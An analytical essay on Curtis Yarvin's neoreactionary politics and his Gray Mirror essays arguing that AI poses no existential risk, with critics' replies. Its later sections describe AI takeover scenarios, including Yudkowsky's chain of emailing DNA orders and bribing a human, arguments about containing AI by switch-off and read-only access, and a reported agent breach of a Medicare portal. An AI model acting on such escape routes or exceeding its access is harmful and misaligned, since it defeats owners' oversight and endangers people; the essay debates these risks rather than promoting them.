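# Curtis Yarvin's Gray Mirror and the neoreactionary view of AI

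## Yarvin's political doctrine and the start of Gray Mirror, 2007 to 2020

Curtis Yarvin (born 1973) is an American software developer and political writer who holds that democracy has failed and that a single ruler should replace it and run the country much as a chief executive runs a company. He first made this case on his blog *Unqualified Reservations*, written from 2007 to 2014 under the name Mencius Moldbug. Since May 2020 he has made it in *Gray Mirror*, a Substack newsletter whose readers include American politicians and investors. He and the British philosopher Nick Land are the founding figures of neoreaction, also called the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian movement that began online in the late 2000s. In 2021 and 2022 Yarvin used the newsletter to argue that AI poses no existential risk, meaning no danger of killing humanity or permanently taking control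 from it.

Yarvin came to politics from programming. He left a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley after a year and a half to join a technology company, and in 2002 he began Urbit, a system that lets people run personal servers. In 2013 he co-founded Tlon to build Urbit, with money from the investor Peter Thiel's venture fund. He left in 2019 and returned in 2024. He brings an engineer's habits to his political writing too. *Reactionary Bricolage* (Rosenberg, 2026) argues that Yarvin's work is new in combining anti-democratic social theory with a computational picture of society.

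### The Cathedral

Yarvin's first post, "A formalist manifesto" (April 2007), treats political violence as an engineering problem. Emptywheel's *Introduction to Yarvin's Formalism* (2025), a critical reading, traces his argument. Yarvin argues that pacifism does not stop violent people. He takes social justice to mean equal shares for everyone, which would require taking from some to give to others, and he says nobody knows how to make the result last. He attributes violence to conflict combined with uncertainty about who would win. His remedy, which he calls formalism, is to write down who actually holds power and treat that power as property with a known owner.

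Yarvin thinks the people who hold power in the United States do not hold it officially. Emptywheel's *Yarvin Explains Why He's Writing* (2025) quotes a 2007 post in which he already described journalists and professors as parts of one institution. He calls that institution the Cathedral, and his shortest definition of it, which appears in Daily Kos' *Neoreactionarism When Gramsci met Ayn Rand* (2022), is "journalism plus academia". He is comparing it to the medieval church, which told people what to believe and was close to the state.

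In Yarvin's theory no one runs the Cathedral, so he has to explain how thousands of competing people reach the same conclusions. His answer is selection. Scholars and reporters compete for attention and standing. Ideas that call for government action guided by experts bring influence to the experts who hold them, while ideas that would leave those experts with nothing to do bring them none. Over decades the first kind crowds out the second, whether or not it is true, without any need for a censor. The neoreactionary blogger Anomaly UK, quoted on the blog Isegoria, called the Cathedral the opposite of a conspiracy. By "conspiracy" he meant any group that plans in private and publishes only what helps it, as the management of every company does, and he saw the Cathedral as what remains when nobody does this.

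This account of incentives is reasonable, and people who dislike Yarvin's politics could accept much of it. It is much weaker as proof that the universities and the press are wrong about any particular thing, since people also converge on an idea when the evidence for it is good. People also sometimes act against these incentives. In the late 1970s, for example, the economist Alfred Kahn, a Cornell professor, ran the federal board that set American air fares and pushed for the law that led to the board's abolition.

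After describing the Cathedral, Yarvin argues that elections do not control the government. According to Moldbug Abridged, a reader's condensation of the 2007 posts, only the White House is still political, and it has little influence over domestic affairs. In this account, members of Congress win re-election 98% of the time and form an "iron triangle" with the agencies and the interest groups around them. The press, the universities and the foundations complete the system. Yarvin compares the result to Rome under Augustus, who kept the forms of the Republic after ending it, and concludes that trying to repair the government by voting is like trying to march through a wall.

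The 98% re-election rate is too weak to support that conclusion, because it doesn't distinguish incumbents who have stopped listening to voters from those who vote exactly as voters want. The argument establishes only that a permanent civil service and settled expert opinion limit what any one election can change.

### A state with shareholders

Yarvin set out his alternative in *Against political freedom* (2007), a post on his blog Unqualified Reservations. He named it neocameralism, after the administrative doctrine of Frederick the Great's Prussia, and admitted he chose the word mainly because a Google search for it found nothing. On this view, a state is a business that owns a country. Its ownership is divided into tradable shares, each carrying one vote and a fixed fraction of the profit. The shareholders elect a board, which hires and fires the managers. Residents are customers and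 have no vote.

Yarvin expects the profit motive to hold the government to account, as elections do elsewhere. If the state is funded by a property tax at a fixed rate, its revenue rises and falls with the price of land, and land is worth more where the streets are safe and the courts are honest. A government that breaks its promises scares buyers away and lowers its own share price. Yarvin infers that such a government would keep its word without any higher authority to compel it, and would leave people free to trade, take drugs, choose their doctors and write what they like. They would have no political freedom, which he defines as the freedom to act to influence government policy, though he allowed that there might be a comment box.

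Yarvin argues from history that such a ruler would be milder than Hitler or Stalin. He groups fascism, communism and liberal democracy together as "demotism", since governments of all three kinds claim to rule for the people. In his account, a dictator has to kill to keep his job because any of the rivals beneath him could take it. A king or chief executive, he argues, holds office under a rule that everyone can see, so a coup is harder to organise and terror is less useful. He wrote that conscription, total war and mass murder were not among the methods of the old royal families, and he found it hard to imagine the First World War in a world where the Hohenzollerns, Habsburgs and Romanovs still reigned and ruled.

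All three families were on their thrones in 1914, and their governments were among those that started the war. Prussia began conscripting peasants by regimental district in 1733, under Frederick the Great's father. The "Anti-Reactionary FAQ", published in 2013 by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, answered the neoreactionaries' historical claims at length, and one of its main points was that kings were seldom secure. Revolts, depositions and wars of succession were common in European monarchies, including England's. Yarvin can reply, as he wrote in 2007, that Prussia had by the end decayed into "quasi-democratic nationalist militarism". But if every monarchy that behaves badly counts as already corrupted by democracy, then no war could count against monarchy, and the historical argument is no longer evidence for anything. Frightened rulers are still more dangerous than secure ones,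 but that gives no reason to think that monarchy makes rulers secure.

*Patchwork* (Moldbug, 2008), a series of posts that later became a book, proposed replacing existing governments with tens or even hundreds of thousands of small sovereign states, each with final authority over its territory. Each state would belong to its own company, which would govern without regard to the residents' opinions. People who disliked their government would move.

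The right to leave is therefore the residents' only real protection, and it is just a promise. Cave Complex's *Patchwork, A Reader* reprints the passage in which Yarvin addresses this problem. He argues that no sovereign can be subject to law, because whoever enforced the law would then be sovereign. Residents sign a contract with the state but cannot enforce it, and if the state closes the border, they become slaves. Yarvin relies on the profit motive to prevent this, because nobody would visit or invest in such a place again. He asks the reader to compare land values in South and North Korea.

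Econlib (2009) passed on the economist Peter Leeson's objection to private government in general, that a monopoly owner makes the most money by extorting tenants as far as they will bear, with or without a contract. The post's answer was that a hotel also has some monopoly power over its guests but loses most of it because they can check out. That is true of hotels, but residents who leave a country give up a job, a language and a family nearby, and the owner can take almost as much as those are worth to them before anyone moves. Yarvin's emigrants also need another state that will accept them, which the old and the sick may not find. As for North Korea, it is very poor, and the family that has ruled it since 1948 has preferred control to land values for three generations, with no shareholder who could dismiss them.

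### A chief executive who will not leave

The scheme therefore depends on the shareholders of each state being able to dismiss its chief executive, who commands the army and could refuse to go. Yarvin wrote in the *Patchwork* series that if they cannot do so by a proper vote, security has failed completely.

His answer is a "cryptographic chain of command". The shareholders hold the master keys through secret sharing, a technique that splits a key among many holders so that rebuilding it takes at least a set number of them. With a thousand equal shares and a threshold of 501, only holders of a majority of the shares can rebuild the key. The owners use it to authorise the board, the board authorises the chief executive, and authority passes down through the officers to the weapons, which contain computers and will not fire without a valid code. If some units rebel, the owners withdraw their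 authority and the rebels' guns stop working. Even a small loyal unit then wins, because its guns still fire.

Yarvin regarded this as essential. In another series of posts, he wrote that the neocameralist state could not have existed before the 21st century because "the technology wasn't there". Anomaly UK's *Checked Power* (2016) quotes the line and agrees that shareholder control of a sovereign state absolutely requires the locks. Anomaly UK otherwise defends the design but doubts that the locks are practical, and so tends to favour an old-fashioned family monarchy.

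The doubt is justified, although the mathematics of secret sharing is sound and the United States has kept coded locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s. A rifle is a much simpler machine, made of a spring, a pin and a barrel, and the code protects only the message that tells it to fire. The people who build, store and repair the guns work for the chief executive, who has years to buy unlocked weapons abroad or have the armourers remove the locks. Timing is also a problem, because if a gun needs fresh permission every hour, an enemy can disarm the whole army by jamming the signal, but if permission lasts for months, the owners cannot withdraw it on the day they need to.

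In Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, Alexander returned to the subject and asked what would stop a dictator from arresting the directors who hold the keys and torturing the keys out of them. He suggested on Yarvin's behalf that the directors might live abroad, or that cryptography might hide who they are and how they voted. But directors living abroad would be within reach of a foreign government, which could use them to switch off its neighbour's army. Secrecy would make it hard to notice that one buyer had collected 501 shares. The locks also wouldn't prevent a less violent method, in which the chief executive and the board agree on flattering accounts and the owners never learn that they have a reason to vote.

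The locks could defeat a sudden coup if every weapon in the army has one and some soldiers stay loyal, but they would probably fail against a ruler with time to prepare.

Even if the locks worked, they would protect the owners from the chief executive but would not protect the residents from the owners. The residents would also face an army that could not mutiny on their behalf.

Other critics have disputed the comparison of states with companies. According to vincentl3, Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who commented on the early posts, objected that the rulers of a sovereign state face quite different incentives from the managers of a firm. Astral Codex Ten explains that the difference arises because a company has a state above it. If Apple's chief executive kept the shareholders' money, American courts would step in, so Apple has never had to solve the problem that the separation of powers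 exists to solve. Compact's *The Fantasy of the CEO Monarch* adds that a board that can depose the chief executive looks very like a parliament that can depose a prime minister. Yarvin had anticipated this objection. He wrote that if the owners disagree about what good government means, factions form and politics returns, so he defined good government as profit, a number on which all the owners can agree.

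### From profit to accountable monarchy

Yarvin later called the system he wants accountable monarchy, meaning one-person rule that some outside body can end. It keeps the chief executive and the power of dismissal from his earlier doctrine but puts less emphasis on profit. In Gray Mirror's *Monarchism and fascism today*, the text of a talk, he says the purpose of government is to nurture and protect all of its human beings, and he maintains that holding a "sovereign CEO" to account is less impossible than it looks. He also distinguishes monarchy from fascism, which he says needs a mass of supporters and therefore creates a mass of enemies.

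Nurturing people is a more humane purpose than profit, but it is harder for a board to judge. The board can check profit in the accounts, while its members could argue forever about whether a ruler is nurturing people properly, and by Yarvin's own reasoning in 2008 that argument is politics. Astral Codex Ten makes the harsher complaint that Yarvin kept the strong ruler but dropped the safeguards without ever explaining why they were no longer necessary.

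In the older writings, supporters of the new regime also had to give up elections, protest and even the wish for power, and to build an institution, the "Antiversity", so reliably truthful that people would transfer their trust to it from the existing government. *Gray Mirror* fits this plan in one respect, since it began as advice for a ruler who did not exist yet. Its full title is *Gray Mirror of the Nihilist Prince*, after the "mirrors for princes" in which medieval and Renaissance authors told rulers how to govern. The first post, which Emptywheel's *The Beginnings of Curtis Yarvin* (2025) quotes, presents the newsletter as a place to draft a book, a manual of public policy for the leader of whatever regime comes next. Yarvin's imagined prince has to please only himself and God, whereas ordinary policy advice has to please a network of influential people before anyone will consider it.

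The book took almost five years. *Gray Mirror: Fascicle I: Disturbance* appeared in January 2025, according to Emptywheel's *Introduction To Series On Curtis Yarvin*, and Yarvin plans three further parts. Meanwhile, the newsletter became looser than a manual in progress. It sells subscriptions, and the archive site for Moldbug's *Unqualified Reservations* recommends subscribing to support his work. The front page of *Gray Mirror* (Yarvin, 2025) listed essays on the American right and on "sovereign accounting" next to notices that he would be in London, Paris or New York and a ticket link for a debate. The same archive site warns that readers who take everything in the old blog literally will end up confused, and that warning applies to the newsletter as well. Yarvin jokes constantly, and it is not always clear which proposals he would defend if pressed.

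### Nick Land and machine intelligence

In defending the joint-stock state, Anomaly UK wrote that the point of having many shareholders is that their private wishes cancel out, which leaves power with a single non-human decision-maker, the "shareholder-value maximiser". He saw this as an advantage because such a decision-maker has a clear and constant goal. Land had been thinking about such non-human decision-makers since the early 1990s, and he had no interest in keeping owners in charge of them.

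Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and later moved to Shanghai. His essay series "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012) took up Yarvin's ideas and gave the movement its second name. In "Machinic Desire" (1993), he had already described the history of capitalism as an artificial intelligence assembling itself from human resources. The mechanism is a feedback loop in which trade pays for better machines, better machines make trade more productive, and the gains go into the next round. Each round leaves people less able to control the process. In "Teleoplexy" (2014), Land treats the growth of capital and the growth of intelligence as one process with no purpose outside itself.

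This puts him at odds with most writing on AI risk, which starts from the orthogonality thesis. The thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have no goal except making paperclips. Land attacked it in "Against Orthogonality", a 2013 post on his blog *Xenosystems*. He began from a point his opponents accept, that a machine will usually do better at any final goal by surviving, gathering resources and becoming more intelligent. Land argued that these drives come from intelligence itself, not from a programmer. In his view, a machine that puts everything into improving its own intelligence will outcompete one that diverts effort to paperclips or human welfare, so competition will eliminate arbitrary goals and leave only the pursuit of intelligence.

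Land's argument depends on assumptions it doesn't establish. A machine designed to make paperclips can recognize the advantage of improving itself and put off making any until it has won, so its goal need not slow it down much during the race. If one system wins outright, the competition ends and nothing remains to eliminate that system's goal. Land has a better case where many systems compete closely and indefinitely, because even small diversions then add up. Even if he is right about where the process leads, people still have to decide whether to welcome it. Land largely does, but for someone who wants humanity to stay in control, the outcome he describes is the catastrophe to avoid.

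Yarvin's design, by contrast, assumes that somebody owns the machine and holds the keys to it. The weapons in *Patchwork* are computers that obey commands, and the archive's blurb for the book advertises "invincible robot armies". Neoreactionaries have never shared a single view of AI. Michael Anissimov, whose defence of monarchy was a main target of Alexander's FAQ, had worked for the Singularity Institute. That research group was founded in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI, but some years later it began to focus on the danger that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work, could destroy humanity. When Yarvin turned to AI in 2021, he agreed with neither Land nor Anissimov.

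## The case against AI existential risk, 2021 and 2022

Yarvin argued in three *Gray Mirror* essays, one from 2021 and two from the summer of 2022, that AI poses no existential risk. He thinks intelligence above that of the smartest humans adds little practical power, a claim he calls the diminishing returns of intelligence. He also thinks an AI is a "natural slave", a phrase he takes from Aristotle, because its owner can always switch it off or restrict it. Either belief, if true, would be enough to support his conclusion, since an AI that gained little power from its intelligence could do little harm even if it escaped, and one that could not escape would be harmless however intelligent it was.

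### A cat, a human and a superintelligence

*Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), by José Luis Ricón, who writes the science blog Nintil, quotes the main passages of Yarvin's 2021 essay. Yarvin imagines a cat with an IQ of 14, a reader with an IQ of 140 and a superintelligence with an IQ of 14,000. The reader understands addition much better than the cat, but the superintelligence understands it hardly any better than the reader. Yarvin defines intelligence as the ability to find useful patterns in data that look chaotic. He says the most useful patterns are also the simplest and easiest to find, so a mind with an IQ of 140 has already found most of them. He adds that even an IQ of 14 is enough to find most of them.

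Addition suits Yarvin's argument because people already do it perfectly. Any task with a ceiling shows diminishing returns near the ceiling, and the example doesn't show how many tasks have a ceiling that low. The best human chess players were nowhere near the ceiling for chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and programs have kept improving since. The cat example also weakens Yarvin's argument. If an IQ of 14 were enough to find most of the useful patterns, the step from cats to humans would have changed little, but it led to vaccines and nuclear weapons.

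Users of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI where many members fear an AI catastrophe, discussed the essay in *What's the LW take on Curtis Yarvin's article about AI safety?*. One user thought differences in kind mattered more than differences in degree. The user argued that AI had solved protein folding after people had failed despite great effort, so a later system might design synthetic life or molecular machines that no human could.

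Yarvin also imagines a supervillain who owns a superintelligent adviser, safely locked in a box. He argues that no advice, even if followed faithfully, would let the villain take over the world. The adviser might make the villain rich, but Jeff Bezos is already rich and cannot turn his money into control of the country. Trading would not be enough either, because even the best funds earn their highest returns on fairly small sums.

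Ricón replied that this is the wrong question, because a human carrying out someone else's plan is slow and has to coordinate with other humans. He asks the reader to imagine that Google's employees are all linked by telepathy, have unlimited memory, and think a hundred times faster than ordinary people. He thinks such a group could threaten humanity given enough time, even if none of them were smarter than a smart human.

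In June 2021 Ricón had linked to Yarvin's essay and said its argument was also his own. On 14 June 2022 he amended this to say that Yarvin had not shown that AI was nothing to worry about. He still accepts that returns to intelligence diminish, since no amount of intelligence lets anyone guess a fair coin toss more than half the time. But he quotes the essayist Gwern, who points out that a small edge often decides a contest, as when a horse wins by a fraction of a second.

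In his reply, Ricón assumes that someone has given the AI the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable and that safety research has failed. He describes what such a system could do but leaves open how likely it is to exist. His reply still answers Yarvin's claim that no AI could do it.

### The exploding collar

Yarvin's second essay, *Do not punch rationalists* (2022), answers *AGI Ruin*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on LessWrong on 5 June 2022. *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute and is the best-known member of the rationalist movement, which grew up around LessWrong.

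Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable AI with a reasonable channel to the outside world could soon make itself independent of human infrastructure. In his example, the AI gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds microscopic machines out of diamond-like material. The machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world, enter people's blood and kill everyone at once. He offers this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do.

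Yarvin attacks the opening step. A browser loads a web page with a GET command, which in principle changes nothing on the server, while ordering a book takes a different command, such as POST. An AI that can send only GET requests can read the internet but cannot bribe anyone. Yarvin asks why anybody would allow more to a program whose workings they cannot understand. He compares every program to a person born with an exploding collar, and argues that whoever has the code to the collar is the master, even if the slave is 10,000 times smarter.

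Aristotle thought a natural slave was better off with a master because he lacked the ability to deliberate. Yarvin calls an AI a natural slave only because it is easy to control, even though it may deliberate better than anyone alive. His argument therefore depends on owners using that control.

Owners have given much of it up because a program that can only read cannot do most of the work they want done. By 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were in ordinary use. Decrypt reported in October 2026 ("Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...") that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code. People still steered or contributed to about 88% of the changes, and the other 12% or so went through without them.

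An agent can also do things nobody asked for. "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026) reported that in June an agent belonging to OpenAI had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, but the government did not hear of the breach until September. The owner of such an agent can still switch it off, but must first notice that something is wrong.

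In the 2021 essay Yarvin had given another reason to think humans would stay in charge. As a user summarised it in the LessWrong thread, computers depend on the physical world for electricity, while people depend much less on computers. The user thought this would be true at first but less so as AI became part of the economy and government. Ricón gives Yarvin some support. He expects the most capable systems to need large, well-guarded data centres, so an AI could not simply copy itself onto home computers. Reviewers of his draft thought he underrated how far engineers could shrink such a system or spread it over many machines.

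Even an AI that can only read is not completely safe. Yarvin had written that an infinite intelligence could not physically send an email with a GET request. Readers replied with real attacks that used only GET requests, and in his third essay, *The diminishing returns of intelligence* (2022), he told them "you are right and I was wrong". He insisted that he was still right in spirit, because infinite intelligence would not be infinitely better at finding servers vulnerable to such attacks.

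One of the weaknesses, Log4Shell, became public in December 2021. It had existed for years in a widely used piece of free software, and a single GET request could make a server run an attacker's code. Earlier that year, Yarvin had written that 99.9% of everything was "mathematically invulnerable to hacking".

### Diamonds, proteins and experiments

Yarvin's objections to the later steps of Yudkowsky's scenario are stronger. He doubts that microscopic diamond machines could work, and sides with the chemist Richard Smalley, who argued against them. Life copes with noise at that scale by being redundant and tolerating constant errors, whereas a diamond motor would have to be almost perfect, and a cosmic ray could wreck it. Even if such machines are possible, Yarvin sees no way for proteins to build them. Making synthetic diamonds takes enormous heat and pressure, he says, and placing atoms one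 at a time takes a vacuum and extreme cold. He also asks why, if living cells could do it, evolution has never given a lizard diamond scales.

The lizard is weak evidence, since evolution never produced a radio either. Manufacturers also grow diamond from gas at less than atmospheric pressure, though at many hundreds of degrees. But Yarvin is right that Yudkowsky's post offers no evidence for the step from protein to diamond. This weakens the example more than the general claim. Ricón leaves out nanotechnology, and his AI still does great harm by stealing money online, setting up companies under false names and hiring people to build robots.

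Yarvin also argues more generally that thought cannot replace experiment. He writes that physicists cannot calculate the boiling point of water to within 10%, although they know the laws that determine it, because the calculation is far too large. Rocket engineers still need test stands for the same reason. An AI that wanted to build killer robots would therefore need a real testing site, where people might notice what it was doing. Ricón called this argument reasonable but not airtight.

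AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, looks like a counterexample. Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. Yarvin answers that AlphaFold has learned only the tricks that evolution uses and has no information about any kind of protein outside its training set.

He put this too strongly. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in "Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model", used AI to design a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. King and colleagues (2025), in "Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models", used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The models in both projects had learned from natural sequences, as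 Yarvin would expect, but they could design proteins and genomes that do not exist in nature.

Both projects also support Yarvin's view that experiments are necessary, because the researchers found out which designs worked by making them. Testing a drug takes even longer. "Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3..." (Insilico Medicine, September 2026) announced the start of a final-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. AI has improved researchers' guesses, but they still have to test them. However, a project that needs 300 tests is much easier to hide than one that needs 300,000, so the protection that Yarvin sees in experiment weakens as the guesses improve.

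### The system administrator and the emperor's nose

At the end of the second essay, Yarvin argues that an AI able to take over the world should also be able to take over a high school. He imagines a brilliant freshman who uses an obedient superintelligence to try to become homecoming king and control the curriculum and staff. Yarvin thinks anyone who was clever at school knows he would fail. But the difference in intelligence between a school's cleverest pupil and its most popular one is very small compared with the differences between species, and humans came to dominate chimpanzees without needing to be popular with them.

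The third essay has a better argument about persuasion. Suppose an AI can plant one line of text where the administrator of a company's servers will read it. He ignores anything that looks strange, and he takes a line in a log file less seriously than an email from his boss. Only a small set of messages could get him to act, and his mind determines which ones, however clever the AI is. Yarvin also cites a rule, which he attributes to military theory, that a commander's IQ should be no more than about 15 points above his subordinates'. A superintelligence could keep to what its listeners understand, but that would limit what it could tell them.

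Some such limit must exist, but human persuaders do not reach it. "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Hidden persuasion, which is closer to Yarvin's example, may be much weaker. "Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views" (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' opinions on an economic policy. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

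Neither experiment tested whether an AI could talk someone into a crime. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario has an easier task. It can write to thousands of people and needs only one who will mix some proteins for money, which would not seem strange to someone who does laboratory work for a living. Ricón doubts that superhuman manipulation is possible and thinks ordinary persuasion and bribery would be enough.

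Yarvin argues that ignorance also limits what an AI can do. He borrows the physicist Richard Feynman's question of how long the Emperor of China's nose is, when nobody has ever seen it. A very intelligent AI could study DNA evidence and portraits of the emperor's relatives, and might guess better than any human. The emperor's doctor, measuring with calipers, would always be more accurate. Yarvin thinks finding a vulnerable server is the same kind of problem.

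He is right about the nose, but the code for much server software is public, and anyone who reads it well enough can find the flaws without measuring anything. The Log4Shell flaw was visible in public code for years. The Associated Press reported in "Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes..." that by November 2026 organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found.

Mathematics is an even cleaner test, because it needs no measurement. Yarvin wrote in the third essay that above the level of a very smart human "relatively few patterns will be left". In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported in "The Mathocalypse" that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely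 new construction. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis".

Some of this mathematical work also shows the speed and parallel effort that Ricón wrote about. In September 2026, Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

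A proof does not by itself give anyone power, and Alpöge guided Claude through much of the work. Breaking cryptography comes closer, because banks and governments rely for protection on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 5 December 2026, "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. Such weaknesses are obviously useful patterns, and AI found them in cryptography already in wide use.

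No AI has taken over the world or tried to, but this does little to decide between Yarvin and Yudkowsky. Yarvin would have predicted it, and Yudkowsky would also have expected no takeover before an AI was strong enough to succeed. His warning is about such systems, and he expects many of the dangers not to appear in weaker ones.

### The theorem about monarchy

Yarvin accepts that people who work on AI risk are sincere, and he wants to give them a better cause. Many of them are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. In *Do not punch rationalists* he tells them that the largest existential risk is "the present global political order". In *The diminishing returns of intelligence* he offers them a "theorem" that the only effective altruism is monarchism.

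Yarvin derives it from two lemmas. Lemma A is that the government is potentially the most effective organisation in any civilisation, because it has the most resources and a monopoly of force. Lemma B is that all effective large organisations are monarchies, meaning that one person commands them from the top down. His examples include armies, restaurants, corporations and the Center for Effective Altruism itself. He argues that an effective altruist should want an effectively altruistic government, which must be a monarchy to be effective. He concludes that the altruist's goal must be an altruistic monarchy or, as he puts it, an accountable one.

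Yarvin's tone is playful, but he means the conclusion. His proof goes wrong at its first step. Effective altruists ask how much good a given amount of money or work will do. Knowing that governments are powerful doesn't help a donor estimate what it would cost to replace one, or how likely the attempt is to end in civil war. A charity that hands out mosquito nets is far weaker than any state but can still be a better use of the money.

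Lemma B is false as it stands. Seven councillors with equal votes have headed the Swiss government since 1848, and Switzerland is not badly run. Even a weaker version of the lemma, that most effective organisations have a single boss, would prove little, because most restaurants that go bankrupt also have a single boss.

The proof also does not cover altruism. Both lemmas concern a government's power to carry out its aims, whatever those are. In the comments, one reader replaced "effective" with "destructive" in Lemma A and kept Yarvin's two reasons, which support the new version just as well. Yarvin moves from a powerful government to a good one by calling the monarchy "accountable" in the last line. Nothing earlier in the proof makes the monarch answer to anyone, and Yarvin still has to explain, as he did in 2008, how anybody would dismiss a ruler who commands the army.

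## AI, work and political control, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few months after Yarvin's third essay on AI risk. By early 2026 he was using a rival model, Anthropic's Claude, at work every day, and his attention had moved from extinction to jobs and government. He discussed both in an interview with the British podcaster Peter McCormack, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed that February. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and did not mention the possibility that it might escape its owners. Nothing he said contradicts his earlier argument, since an AI no cleverer than a competent engineer can still put engineers out of work if it is faster and cheaper.

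### What people are for

Since at least 2013, when he wrote *Sam Altman is not a blithering idiot* (Yarvin, 2013), Yarvin had worried about technology leaving people without useful work. Altman, then a start-up investor, co-founded OpenAI two years later. The Moldbug archive site recommends the post as the most concise introduction to Yarvin's economics.

Altman had written that most people want their lives to get better every year. Yarvin replied that they should want to become better people, which is different from having more fun. He mocked the official inflation figures for treating an improved computer at the same price as a price cut, and asked how many times more fun an iPad is than an Apple II. He then drew up accounts for the state as if it were a business, listing its assets as land and buildings, equipment, and people, whom he calls "human chattel". Most of the value is in the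 people, and in these accounts a heroin addict is a damaged asset. He concluded that an owner who wants to maximise the country's value will want informed, reliable and capable residents, and will count a technology that makes them useless as a loss, however much it lets them consume.

In the interview, Yarvin said he was stopping his programmers from writing code by hand. AI now solved problems in two hours that would once have taken them weeks. He had not fired anyone, because his engineers had all been able to become "architects", who decide how the software should work and leave the AI to write it. He still had to guide Claude closely when the work was unlike anything it had seen before. But he foresaw a problem, because the best preparation for being an architect was ten years of writing code, which nobody would be doing any more.

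Optimists about AI and jobs often appeal to the Jevons paradox. When something becomes cheaper to make, people may buy so much more of it that the total work needed to make it does not fall. Yarvin thinks this could happen with software but not with graphic design, because product managers will just ask the AI for a picture. He expects translators, accountants and lawyers to lose work too, and said he would take Claude to his own family court case. He also allowed that AI might plateau, though it has not done so yet.

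Studies of employment give Yarvin some support. "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), used American payroll records and found that since late 2022 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. That is the pattern to expect if firms keep their architects and stop training new ones. "Lost in Translation", by Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025), found that employment of translators grew more slowly in American regions where people used Google Translate more.

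However, "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) followed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. The data come from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do a day's work on their own, so we can infer little from them about what happens next.

People have also blamed machines for unemployment that had other causes. Even Yudkowsky was sceptical of this danger in 2013, when he argued in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* that automation was advancing too steadily to explain why people who had lost their jobs after the financial crisis could not find new ones. Germany had the same machines as everyone else, yet its unemployment rate fell from 11% to 5% between 2006 and 2012. This was a good argument about the machines of the time, but it assumes that progress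 is steady and that people can move to other work. Yarvin fears that AI will learn the other work too.

### The resource curse and the shoe police

Yarvin thinks a country that depends on AI could come to resemble one that depends on oil. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries that find oil to end up badly governed and sometimes poorer. In Yarvin's account, oil money makes it easier to buy goods abroad than to make them at home, so other industries die. Soon a handful of people produce nearly all of the national income, and everyone else, with nothing to sell that others want, can get a share only through politics. He blames this process for Venezuela's decline and expects AI to have the same effect, with data centres in place of oil wells.

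Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) develop the same comparison at length in "The Intelligence Curse". They add that a government which gets its revenue from AI has less reason to educate its people or keep them healthy.

The comparison is a good one, but oil does not ruin every country that has it. Yarvin said Venezuela was the only country in South America with really substantial oil, though Brazil now pumps far more. Norway has lived partly on oil since the 1970s and is rich and well governed. It already had an elected parliament and an honest civil service when the oil came, and it put much of the money into a publicly owned fund. The fate of an oil state seems to depend a great deal on who controls the income and whether anyone can dismiss them. Norway's voters can dismiss the people who control it, which is awkward for Yarvin.

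Yarvin's remedy is for governments to stop aiming economic policy at output and instead try to match the demand for labour to the supply, so that somebody needs the work of every normal, healthy person. He says output mostly measures how much fun the economy produced. He rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he thinks people would be living like children if they depended on it.

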